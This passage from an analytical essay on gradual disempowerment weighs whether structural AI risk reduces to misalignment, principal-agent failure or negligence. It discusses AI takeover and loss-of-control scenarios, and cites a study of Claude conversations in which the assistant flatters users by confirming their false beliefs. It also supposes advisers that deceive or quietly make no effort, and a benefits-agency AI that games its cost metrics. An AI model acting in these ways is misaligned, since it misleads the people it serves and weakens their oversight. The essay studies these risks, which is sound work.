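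AI could also replace the people who carry out a government's orders. A ruler who tells soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, and police officers, judges and clerks all use some discretion in applying the rules. AI officials would appeal to a government because they would not take bribes, build their own following or object on grounds of conscience. An automated security force might also detect and stop a protest before it grew.

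*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how officials could lose the ability to govern while keeping their offices. In this scenario, institutions keep moving money and experts from prevention to the most visible crisis, and they come to treat slow human deliberation as a burden. Each time they bypass it, people get less practice at making and challenging decisions. Elections continue, but representatives mostly approve what the AI recommends. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. These figures depend on the assumptions of an abstract model and are not a forecast.

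Davidson finds much of the argument about ordinary citizens convincing, but he thinks it describes a concentration of power. He asks how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose their power. Because there are few leading states and companies, he guesses that a few dozen people could reach an agreement fairly easily. They would face the same choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain, and truthful AI could warn them of what was coming. In the worst case, they could sit in a bunker while their AI systems competed, and claim the proceeds afterwards.

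Kulveit replied that states and large companies don't work like that, because the person nominally in charge is often more a servant of the institution than its principal. A prime minister who ignores her party, her officials and the courts does not stay in office for long. He and his co-authors therefore assume that a government's AI would serve the government as an institution rather than its leaders. In the discussion of the paper itself, one of its authors said that leaders receive power, money and status in exchange for serving the institution, often without noticing the bargain.

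The British monarchy is Kulveit's example of formal power without real power. British officials still do many things in the name of the king, who decides very few of them. Similarly, a future president might sign whatever the government's AI systems had prepared.

A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power gradually and peacefully. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed. James II also resisted Parliament and lost his throne to someone who accepted tighter limits. Americans rebelled against taxes imposed in the king's name, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. After that, British kings could see that they might lose their thrones or their lives if they resisted. The commenter thought the AI equivalent would be a violent takeover of some countries, followed by the peaceful surrender of others, which is much closer to the usual story of misaligned AI.

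Other explanations involved less violence. The same commenter noted that kings and aristocrats read commoners who argued for wider political rights, and that some were sincerely persuaded. Another participant argued that medieval kings were never as powerful as they claimed. Nobles supported them because they were useful for settling disputes, and had less reason to do so when kings later gained something closer to absolute power.

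In all these accounts, kings lost power to other people, namely Parliament, ministers and eventually voters. Their loss shows that a title doesn't guarantee control, which is a fair answer to anyone who relies on formal power alone. But it is not a precedent for an institution escaping everyone's control.

One of the paper's authors suggested that a leader could also lose power by accepting a deal that keeps him rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI takes over and does as it likes. If many leaders accepted such deals, others would have to follow or fall behind. Davidson thought that this scenario involved misalignment, since the leader could otherwise hand over to an AI that represented his interests. The author disagreed and said that the leader faced a hard trade-off. But if the leader could choose an aligned successor at no disadvantage, he would have no reason to accept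 a worse one. The author added that his real objection was that the alignment tax would be large, so competition would stop people from using aligned systems even if they knew how to build them. In that case, as in the production web, the catastrophe requires both misalignment and competition.

### Losses that feed each other

Economy, culture and state may keep each other in check. Voters can regulate companies, for example, and public opinion can restrain governments. The paper argues that the same connections can also spread harm. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence politicians and public attitudes. Companies that profit from AI could do the same, and then use friendlier laws to make more money.

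Using one system to fix a problem in another can also reduce people's influence over the first. If AI takes people's jobs and the state supports them with taxes on AI, the economic problem may be solved. But citizens who used to fund the state would now depend on it for their income. The state would have more power over them and, because it relied less on their taxes, less reason to respond to what they want.

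Davidson asked why feedback between the three systems wouldn't instead strengthen people's influence, since people start with a lot of it in all three. Suppose that losing 1 point of influence over the economy makes people lose *k* points over the state, which makes them lose *k*² more over the economy, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total loss is 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*). That is 2 points if *k* is 0.5 and 10 points if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left or something else stops the process. The same arithmetic applies to gains, so we can't tell from feedback alone whether people will gain or lose influence.

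The authors believe that the loss of human work gives the first push in the wrong direction. They do not estimate anything like *k*, but they propose that researchers look for warning signs of such loops and measure people's influence over each system. Davidson accepts that ordinary competition could make people favour handing power to AI even if they stayed rich, but he would describe this as pressure to hand power to misaligned AI. He is unsure how much to worry if the AI never seeks power.

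### Which link fails?

The claim that structural risk reduces to principal-agent failure looks more promising for the state than it did for the freight companies. Suppose citizens elect a legislature, which sets the rules and budget of a benefits agency, and the agency runs on an AI system that does what the agency wants. The agency wants to report low costs and few wrong payments. The AI achieves both by making the forms so demanding that many eligible people give up.

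The AI system did what the agency wanted, but the agency failed the legislature, which wanted those people to receive their money. If legislators can't understand the AI's rules, this is an ordinary case of a principal being unable to monitor an agent. If they understand the rules but no longer care, the legislature has failed the citizens. The table shows how AI could affect each link.

| Link | What has helped to keep it working | What AI could change |
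|---|---|---|
| Citizens and legislature | Votes, and the state's need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers | Citizens keep their votes but lose most of their other leverage |
| Legislature and agency | Budgets, hearings, and officials who can explain or leak | Rules and records become too complex for legislators to check |
| Agency and the staff or AI that carry out its work | Instructions, supervision and pay | AI follows instructions more exactly, and nobody is left to refuse |

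Suppose, for illustration, that three links connect citizens to the AI, and each passes on 90% of what the previous party wanted. Citizens then get about 73% of what they wanted (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). Perfectly loyal AI at the last link raises this to 81%. But if citizens lose so much leverage that the first link passes on only 30%, they get 27% even with perfectly loyal AI. Real losses would not multiply so neatly, but aligning the AI can still fix only the last link.

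Making a government's agents more reliable can even weaken citizens' control over the government. A government whose soldiers might refuse an order has a reason to avoid giving outrageous ones. If it replaces them with perfectly obedient machines, citizens lose that check on the government, which is supposed to act as their agent. For ordinary citizens, gradual disempowerment largely reduces to principal-agent failure, because they can no longer enforce what they want. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds an explanation of why citizens could lose that ability in many countries at about the same time.

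The reduction to misalignment or principal-agent failure works less well when governments compete. A legislature might automate its army because its citizens want protection from a rival that has done the same. Every agent in both countries could be faithful, and both peoples could still end up with governments they can't control. The reduction also works less well when citizens have come to want what AI-run media promotes, because they may then get exactly what they ask for.

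It is also hard to decide whether an institution can be a principal. Kulveit asked Davidson to specify whom the government's AI would be aligned with. He argued that if it serves the American government as a whole, no human has real power over it and officials merely approve its decisions. If it serves the president personally, he argued, the country moves from a republic towards a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee the first outcome and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people.

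Both questions are hard to answer in general, but laws and constitutions make it difficult for any one official to redirect a government. They exist partly to prevent the dictatorship that Kulveit describes. If an AI system enforced such rules perfectly, it might also stop well-meaning officials from making changes. An institution's official aims can also differ from what it rewards. The benefits agency's official aim is to support people in need, but it may promote managers who keep costs down.

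Duvenaud gave a more concrete example in the 2025 discussion. A government deploys a slightly superhuman AI, and officials argue over whether its written principles should put world peace or national interests first. The AI ends up with a muddled mixture of instructions, which factions keep trying to edit. The resulting system promotes the growth of one power structure, while everyone else permanently loses influence. He and his co-authors think the misalignment of our civilisation is "possibly a second alignment problem".

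This example narrows the disagreement with Greenblatt. He agreed that aligning AI to an arbitrary target that is seriously misaligned with humanity, whether through infighting or for other reasons, could cause existential problems. He also agreed that aligning every AI system as closely as possible to something like a non-profit's mission would be dangerous. His confidence in single-single alignment applies to AI that serves actual people, who can notice and object when they are losing power.

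Whether Duvenaud's example counts as misalignment depends on who the principal is. If no one in the government wants the result, the AI could be described as misaligned with all of them. It could also be said that the government as a body wanted each compromise it wrote into the instructions, and that the AI carried them out faithfully. The first description supports the reduction to misalignment, but the remedy is the same under both. Even if the AI followed its instructions perfectly, the government would still need a better way of deciding what they should be.

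### Davidson's verdict and the missing story

Davidson concludes that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misalignment or end with power concentrated among a few humans. The exchanges above support the second possibility more than the first. The loss of wages, the rentier state and the obedient army could all cause most people to lose power while a few keep it, even if no AI system disobeys. He acknowledges that this route differs from a coup, since the elite may never set out to seize power and may simply let markets and cultural change weaken everyone else.

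Another participant in the 2025 discussion asked for one simple story, plausible at every step, that ended with AI systems in charge and pursuing values no human endorsed while the remaining humans starved. A story that ended with rich shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians in charge would not count. The participant could not see how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, or why no politician would win an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues to AI gods. The participant also listed three properties of today's world that made such an ending less likely, and asked which would fail first.

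One author replied that serious disempowerment was possible even if none of the three failed completely, and expected the one concerning legal rights for AI to weaken first. AI systems that could own property would help explain how shareholders lost their position, but the author did not describe how this would happen. The author added that gradual disempowerment was interesting largely because it makes an AI takeover more likely. That is a good reason to study it, though on this view structure matters partly as a cause of more familiar risks.

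Davidson tried to write a story himself, in which there are about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and AI systems are misaligned but do not seek power. To keep up, people have to use AI systems that divert more than 99% of the value to the systems' own purposes. New ideologies make this seem acceptable, and rivals can't agree to stop because no bloc's AI can inspect another's without learning secrets. Nobody needs to die, but almost none of the universe's resources go to anything humans value.

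He then tried to tell the story with alignment solved, which was harder. He had to suppose that companies and governments would choose not to use truthful AI, so that hardly anyone would be warned. He found the result more convincing than he had expected, but he didn't think the risk was large. He rates this kind of scenario ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment.

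That figure is a guess, and Davidson described his post as very rough notes after a couple of days with the paper. If someone gave each of the other two outcomes a 10% chance, the figure would imply a 1% chance for this one, which would still deserve attention. One of the paper's co-authors similarly objected that a risk doesn't have to match the largest ones to be worth considering. Davidson agreed and qualified his summary.

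Other people's guesses are very different from Davidson's. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. A participant in the discussion of the paper put the chance of either gradual disempowerment or extreme power concentration with a loss of democracy at about 40%. These estimates don't directly contradict Davidson's, because Critch did not assume that alignment would be solved, and the 40% includes the power concentration that Davidson considers more likely.

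Davidson also thinks that much of the work on this problem can wait, because a gradual process would give people time to understand it and they could use powerful AI to help. The paper raises the concern that the process would damage the means of correcting it, such as elections, protests and a public that can recognise what is happening. Waiting would therefore be safer for problems that people can reverse, such as a badly designed tax, than for the replacement of an army that might have refused orders.

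### A society that fights back

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios underestimate how people would react. In his view, *Gradual Disempowerment* describes feedback that worsens the danger but leaves out feedback that would limit it. He does not claim that the risk reduces to misalignment, and he accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment.

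Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when people destroyed threshing machines. Workers in creative industries have already gone on strike over AI, and many workers whose jobs are at risk today are highly skilled and may be better able to organise. Jedlička can imagine a conflict between "AI loyalists", whose income depends on AI companies, and a resistance movement of people who have lost jobs or freedom. If people expect very powerful AI, their reaction could stop or redirect it before it arrives. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

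He also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union has stronger traditions of regulation and job protection than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party controls China's economy and public debate more tightly. People might therefore lose influence in one country but not in another, or lose it in a different way.

This is a serious objection to any story in which people passively lose everything. In the earlier arithmetic, protests and new laws would lower *k*, perhaps by enough to stop the losses from growing. But the paper does discuss resistance, and predicts that AI-equipped security forces will make protest less effective. It also warns that a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI to protect its people may be left with less power than countries that don't. Different national paths would then help only if the cautious countries could still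 compete. Jedlička notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order.

Much therefore depends on when people resist. Jedlička allows that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it. Workers who strike while companies still need them can demand limits on AI, and protesters have some protection while soldiers can still refuse to shoot. If the unrest came only after AI had replaced workers and soldiers, people would have far less to bargain with.

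## Whether aligned AI advisers would prevent it

People can resist in time only if they see the danger in time, and an AI system that was loyal to them could presumably point it out. This thought leads to the strongest argument for the claim that structural risk reduces to misalignment. It has three premises:

1. People do not want to lose control of their future.
2. If some way of running a company or country would cost them that control, an aligned and capable AI system will foresee this and tell them.
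3. They will then act on the advice, or let the AI system bargain for them.

If all three premises hold, people stay in control. So if people lose control, at least one premise was false. A defender of reduction concludes that their AI systems can't have been aligned, but this follows only if people would have asked for advice, listened to it and been able to act on it.

In the 2025 discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Greenblatt argued that advice from AI systems would help people avoid losing power. He expects developers to train AI systems to give advice, and expects people to ask them what would happen under various forms of governance. If the systems say that one form would leave all humans powerless, he expects people to choose another. He thinks people would not need personal AI representatives for this advice, because ordinary AI systems would also be useful advisers unless they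 deliberately misled people or secretly made no effort. He can imagine large groups of people being deluded, but he thinks the most powerful people would ask for advice before the organisations they run could delude them.

He conceded that problems requiring coordination might be different, but he thought selfishness would be enough to keep some humans in power. A shareholder who learns that a new charter would put the company's AI beyond her control will vote against it for her own sake, whatever other companies do. If a few organisations escaped their owners' control anyway, the rest of the world could use the courts against them. At worst, they would probably take only part of the world's resources.

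The freight boards did ask for advice, and they cut the three-day review because of it. Selfish boards would not keep the review, but each might keep its right to dismiss its AI system or change its instructions, which costs much less. This is the right that matters to Greenblatt, who thinks it is fine to hand decisions to AI as long as people ultimately decide how to spend the profits.

### Copying a rival's strategy

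Greenblatt's argument relies on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI system could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of influence. They could decide later what to do with it. The name comes from an argument that the second player can't have a winning strategy in games such as noughts and crosses. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy herself, because an extra mark is never a disadvantage.

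People could not carry out a machine's strategy without aligned AI. If a rival builds factories and reinvests the income, people's own AI systems can do the same for them. Christiano noted that people also want things other than influence over the distant future. Suppose an unaligned AI system has 1% of the world's resources and spends it all on future influence, while humans have 99% and spend a tenth of it that way. The AI system would get 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of the influence. Christiano regarded this as a one-time advantage, which a human majority might reverse by taxing those who save most.

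Keeping people alive is a more serious difficulty, because a rival without people to protect can use weapons that would kill its opponents' people. Greenblatt therefore adds the condition that people can survive attacks with technologies such as bioweapons. He is optimistic that people could survive such attacks within a year or two of having wildly superhuman AI, but he thinks the period before that could go very badly.

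The assumption also protects only the influence people already have. A commenter on one of Kulveit's posts cited Thomas Piketty's argument that large fortunes tend to earn higher returns than small ones, partly because some investments require a large initial sum. Even if everyone's AI advisers were equally skilled, the richest people's share could then grow until almost everyone else had no influence. This would be a serious harm, but it would leave some humans in control, which is all Greenblatt claims.

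### Could an adviser see it coming?

One participant in the 2025 discussion described two views of what a capable AI system would notice. On the first, an aligned system with general intelligence would warn people about gradual disempowerment and help them prevent it. If the system couldn't notice the problem, people couldn't either, so there would be little point in worrying about it now.

On the second view, AI systems could be superhuman at most valuable work and still be poor at this. Companies build what sells. Developers can also train a system to write software by running the code and checking the result, but they can't check within a training run whether a change to company law will weaken voters in thirty years. The way developers align a system may also leave gaps in its abilities. For example, a system trained never to question its user's beliefs might be bad at noticing which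 of those beliefs are dangerous.

The second view seems plausible for the next generation or two of AI systems, but it is harder to defend for systems that outperform people at everything. A superhuman adviser could warn a government against replacing its whole army without being certain about the next thirty years. But Kulveit expects that by the time such advisers exist, weaker AI will have already spread through the companies and governments that build them, making people less important and changing those institutions' incentives. The advice could then come too late to be most useful.

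The participant also suggested that an AI system might seem perfectly aligned and show its misalignment only over long periods, so people might have to stay involved for decades. Another participant replied that gradual progress can still be fast, and that it might take only months or years to reach alignment good enough to last. If the first participant is right, the harm is a slow case of misalignment, which supports the view that structural risk reduces to misalignment or principal-agent failure.

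### The "Law of Conservation of Wisdom"

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was torn about the adviser argument. When optimistic, he agreed with Greenblatt. When pessimistic, he proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI system that serves the preferences of unwise people will not supply the wisdom they lack. For example, if a director doesn't want to think about what will happen in ten years, a system that respects her wishes may not make her do so.

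Byrnes also objected to inferring misalignment from an unhappy ending. People's preferences conflict, especially when the present competes with the future. A director may want to keep control of her company, but also to avoid a quarrel with her colleagues and to go on believing that the company is well run. No adviser can satisfy all three wishes. If an AI adviser satisfies the other two and she loses control, she may be miserable, but it did follow her preferences. Byrnes thought Christiano had mistakenly inferred misalignment in this way when he asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't warn its board.

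A defender might answer that an aligned system should give more weight to the preferences that matter most, such as not ending up dead or powerless. Byrnes considered this reply too. He pointed out that the wisdom would then come from the developers, who had decided which of the user's preferences should win. He welcomed such a system but saw three problems with it:

- The people who decide how to train and use AI are not yet wise, and they may not want a system like this.
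- Developers would have to solve difficult philosophical questions about what people really value.
- The system would deliberately change its users' minds, although many safety researchers want humans to stay in control of AI and correct its mistakes.

Byrnes could think of optimistic answers to all three, but he wasn't sure he believed them.

His first objection to the inference is sound, but the law is too strong as a general rule. People often become wiser by hearing facts from someone they trust, and a director who learns that her company will escape her control may find she cares more than she had thought. The law applies best to people who would rather not hear the facts. Another participant pointed to climate change, where a United Nations panel has given governments detailed scientific warnings for decades and they have still done too little. This example weakens Greenblatt's argument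 less than it might seem to, since a leader who ignores climate warnings usually doesn't lose his own power as a result.

Greenblatt's opponent in the same discussion doubted even this. He expected leaders focused on immediate political survival to push out those who worry about the long run. Those who remained would feel powerful while they handed more and more decisions to AI. He also thought it would be suicidal for an organisation to spend hours or weeks on human deliberation once AI could simulate a meeting in seconds. Greenblatt replied that he only expected people to ask at some point whether they were about to lose control, not to make every decision themselves. A company has time to ask that even if it can't debate every contract.

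### What people ask of AI today

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how people use AI advice in private life. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and a third is Duvenaud.

They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Because a transcript seldom reveals what someone values, they mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. A conversation has this potential if, for example, the AI system confirms a user's delusion, or the user lets it decide who is morally right or make decisions about her relationships.

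One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, though this is a fairly lenient test with only four levels. The table gives some of the results.

| What the model found | How often |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300 |
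| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs and acted on them | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about software development | below 1% |

The rates of actual distortion are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following the advice may never come back to say so. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would still be about 76,000 conversations a day.

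Most often the user looked for confirmation of a false belief, the AI system gave it enthusiastically, and the user built on it. The system seldom invented the belief. Some users sent messages that the system had written for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most of those who had adopted distorted beliefs went on believing them.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at user ratings of Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher proportion of thumbs-up than conversations did on average. In a separate test on artificial prompts, a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer. The researchers suggest that training on people's immediate preferences may be a mistake, but also that people may genuinely want to defer.

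These results give some support to Byrnes's worry about who decides how to train AI. The users in these conversations did ask for advice and rarely pushed back, but they had no adviser who disagreed with them. A company that trained its AI to earn high ratings might never give them one. A defender of reduction could reasonably call a flattering chatbot misaligned, at least with users who later regret what it helped them do, but it is less clear whether the label fits when the user remains pleased.

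The study provides very little evidence about the advisers that Greenblatt has in mind. A board deciding whether to give up its right to dismiss an AI system has lawyers, large sums at stake and a reason to seek a second opinion, unlike a lonely person asking whether her partner loves her. Users who click thumbs-up are also not a random sample, and the models of 2025 were far from the wise and loyal advisers in the argument. Conversations with disempowerment potential became more common in the rating data over the year, but this could be because different users gave feedback or people came to trust AI more.

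### Conflicting values and the self-unalignment problem

Kulveit calls Byrnes's difficulty about conflicting preferences the self-unalignment problem, because people are not fully aligned with themselves. He worries about what happens when AI systems repeatedly work out what someone would want after further thought. In iterated amplification, which Christiano proposed, a person works with AI assistants, the team's work is used to train a better assistant, and the process repeats. If the person starts with conflicting values, Kulveit expects that small choices about which value takes priority could lead to almost any result, including terrible ones. He recalls discussing this with Christiano years earlier and says it was one of their real disagreements.

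He compares it to arguing with a clever moral philosopher who gets you to accept one reasonable principle after another, until you seem to have agreed to let seagulls peck out your eyes. One sensible response is to refuse to argue, but an AI system would be much better at this kind of argument than any philosopher.

Another participant agreed that extrapolated values could end up anywhere, but thought this hardly mattered for human survival. If an AI system follows instructions, its owner can tell it not to extrapolate her values to conclusions that involve killing or torturing her. The problem would then affect only ambitious plans to build an AI system that acts on humanity's extrapolated volition.

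This reply deals with the seagulls, but it is less helpful to the director who wants control, harmony and a good opinion of her company. Her adviser faces a conflict even without extrapolating her values, because she already has all three wishes. It must decide which facts to mention first and how strongly to press them, and those choices can affect what she decides. She could tell it to warn her whenever she is about to lose control permanently, even if she will hate hearing it. That instruction would solve much of the problem if she gave it early enough. Kulveit observes that current AI systems already do a lot of value extrapolation, sometimes with surprisingly sane results, but he doesn't want to rely on luck or on future systems to solve the problem.

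### Whose adviser is it?

An adviser may also be loyal to someone other than the person it advises. When Greenblatt said that "we" would ask AI systems for advice, Kulveit asked who "we" were. He imagined an AI system with many overseers loyal to the government. It tells a user that people are gradually losing power, and that only massive government reform would prevent this. But it can't tell her how to destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and get them both into trouble, so it offers her mental health advice instead.

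The AI system in this example has foresight and is honest. It is also loyal, if we can treat an institution as its principal. The user still gets no help, so the third premise fails without any misalignment. However, Kulveit makes his case easier by treating reform as subversion. An AI system that obeys the law could still help the user write to her representative, join a party or organise a campaign. His example is most worrying in a country where those things are also illegal.

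In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), Greenblatt proposed giving people their own aligned AI representatives and wrote that the problem would be mostly resolved if these helped people use their current power effectively. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, replied that such representatives would help at the margin but not be enough, because companies and states would have AI systems too.

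Kulveit supposes, for illustration, that individuals now have 60% of the world's agency, or ability to pursue goals, while companies and states have 20% each. If AI made all of them twice as effective, these shares would not change. But if it made individuals twice as effective and companies and states ten times as effective, individuals' share would fall to about 23% (120/520), although every person could do more than before.

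He gives two reasons to expect such a gap. First, a large company can already hire better lawyers than you can, but you might outsmart a human lawyer. You probably won't outsmart the company's AI system if it can afford one much more powerful than yours. Second, companies today suffer because their knowledge is spread over many people who misunderstand each other. AI systems working for one company could share information almost perfectly, while those representing a million individuals would have a million different goals. One commenter replied that AI systems representing individuals might also coordinate much better than human negotiators do, at least if they shared some values.

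Another critic of Greenblatt's proposal asked what a representative could do for a worker who has little to bargain with because nobody needs her labour. The critic also doubted that governments would refrain from interfering with such a scheme. A government might require every representative to put the law ahead of its user's wishes, which sounds reasonable, and then change the law. The worker may still have a vote, and a good representative could help her use it, but this also depends on the state.

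Kulveit similarly thinks people need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens, so personal AI can't replace good institutions. A commenter on his post proposed a vast parliament in which every citizen has an equally powerful AI representative. This would address the gap in ability, but someone would have to set it up while citizens still had enough influence to demand it.

These objections are strong if the aim is to protect ordinary people, but weaker against Greenblatt's claim that some humans would stay in control. Kulveit counts companies as agents separate from the people who own them, whereas Greenblatt would expect shareholders to benefit from a company's greater power. One commenter asked Kulveit why companies would end up doing things catastrophic for their own shareholders, and the figures of 60, 20 and 20 don't show why they would.

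### When only half of the decision-makers listen

One participant suggested it might not matter if many people ignored their advisers. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, those who listened would keep their share of influence. If only 1% of people listened, they might keep a hundredth of the influence humanity could have had, which would be a large loss but not a total one. They could also help others listen.

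Byrnes answered that solving some problems requires almost everyone to act sensibly. In his first example, half of the decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate a treaty to stop a race to cut oversight, but the race continues because the other half think the idea is stupid. His second example was from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when US rules held back testing. If half of the officials had asked an AI system how to allow testing, and the other half had asked how to follow the letter of the law and avoid embarrassment, testing might still have been illegal.

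How much partial cooperation achieves depends on the problem. In the earlier example of a thousand companies, each gains 1 by racing but suffers 10 of damage when they all race, which leaves it with −9. If half of them follow their advisers and agree not to race, the damage to each company falls to 5, so those in the agreement get −5 and the others get −4. Everyone is better off than when all of them raced, although each company in the agreement would still gain by leaving it. Any agreement with more than 100 members would leave its members with more than −9.

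The freight companies are in a worse position, because if only two of them agree to keep the three-day review, those two may go bankrupt. Byrnes's objection is therefore strongest where competitors can replace those who restrain themselves, and weaker where each party's restraint reduces a shared harm.

Duvenaud accepted that an AI system truly aligned with one party would try to help it avoid such traps. He thought the outcome would depend mainly on how hard it was to coordinate. If coordination is easy, people may be fine, but if it is hard, they might knowingly fall into the trap.

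### Letting AI systems design the cooperation

In her 2021 exchange with Critch, Kosoy argued that if each AI system is aligned with its owner, the owners can ask these systems to design more cooperative ones. Even AI systems that do not cooperate at first would have a reason to change themselves to cooperate, as long as they thought there was a small chance that others would do the same. She concluded that solving single-single alignment might plausibly be enough to solve cooperation as well, though she wanted more research.

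Her second point works in the earlier dilemma between two freight companies. Suppose that A's delegate plans to race, but could replace itself with a program that restrains itself only if B is running the same one. If B's delegate makes the same change, A gets 3. If it doesn't, both companies race and A gets 1, as it would have anyway. If the chance that B's delegate changes is *p*, A gains 2*p* on average by changing. This is positive however small *p* is, provided that the change itself doesn't reduce A's payoff. If it reduces the payoff by 0.1, *p* has to be above 5% for A to gain.

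However, B might cheat by showing the right program while secretly running one that races, which would leave A with 0 instead of 1. Changing is still worthwhile for A if fewer than two-thirds of the rivals who show the right program are cheating. But a successful cheat gets 4, so the proportion of cheats could be high unless the AI systems or their owners find a reliable way to check which program is running.

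There may also be many possible agreements, and two programs that each insist on a different one will keep racing. For example, one company may prefer a three-day review and another a two-day review. More capable AI systems might be good at settling such differences, but that would depend on their bargaining skill rather than their loyalty. Their owners would also have to permit an agreement. Directors who distrust their rivals might forbid it, and antitrust law might prevent it even if every director was willing.

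Kosoy's argument is a strong reason to doubt that capable, aligned AI systems would remain trapped in a race that all their owners wanted to end, but it does not show that they would escape in time. If one company could permanently win the market within a month, or one country could defeat another in that time, the AI systems would have to design, check and agree on a solution before then.

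## Whether misuse or negligence is always to blame

If structural risk reduces to misuse or negligence, then every structural catastrophe happens because somebody meant harm, seized power, or took less care than they reasonably could have. This could be true even if every AI system were loyal and gave excellent advice. For example, if AI advisers warned everybody about a dangerous race and people raced anyway, it would be natural to blame the people.

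### Known risks and "accidents"

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger objects mainly to treating accidents and misuse as the only two possibilities. He also thinks the word "accident" makes an obvious risk sound unpredictable, and told one reader that "a known side-effect is not an accident." He expects companies to deploy AI without properly accounting for the harm to others, which he regards as normal for any technology with large side effects unless regulation prevents it. If this leads to disaster, he does not think that good intentions, or the fact that nobody predicted the exact failure, will excuse them.

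Several readers did not think the word "accident" excused anyone. Byrnes pointed out that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah mentioned the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing. He objected to "structural" because it sounds as if no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point and saw a rhetorical case against "structural". But he worried that without the word people would conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that make them less careful.

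Shah and Krueger can both be right. If a company skips a safety test because its rivals have skipped theirs, a court can hold it responsible, and a regulator can still expect the next company to skip the test too. So reducing structural risk to negligence requires showing both that someone was at fault and that the care we could reasonably have asked of people would have prevented the catastrophe.

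Byrnes described a case in which it is hard to say who is to blame. Generals in two countries each tell their AI to win a war, killing enemies and bystanders if necessary, and the two systems together kill everyone. Byrnes did not want to call this an accident, since each AI was helping its side to win as instructed, and he did not necessarily want to call either side a bad actor. Krueger replied that it would be odd to say anyone had intended this outcome. A defender of the reduction could call the generals reckless for accepting the deaths of bystanders, but that charge is less convincing against a general whose country was attacked and would otherwise have been destroyed.

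### A race to build the first powerful AI

To judge how careful a competitor could reasonably be, it helps to know what it would lose by taking care and what that care would achieve. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

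For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.5 and then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

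Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All *n* teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se* to the team, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

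*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise the chance of a disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team. Suppose the lead is 0.3, *e* is 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety of 0.6. The second team could catch up by cutting its own safety to 0.3, which would be worth 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3, so the second team gains nothing by catching up. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

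In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risks than stronger ones. The table gives the chance of disaster according to the model's formulas when µ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
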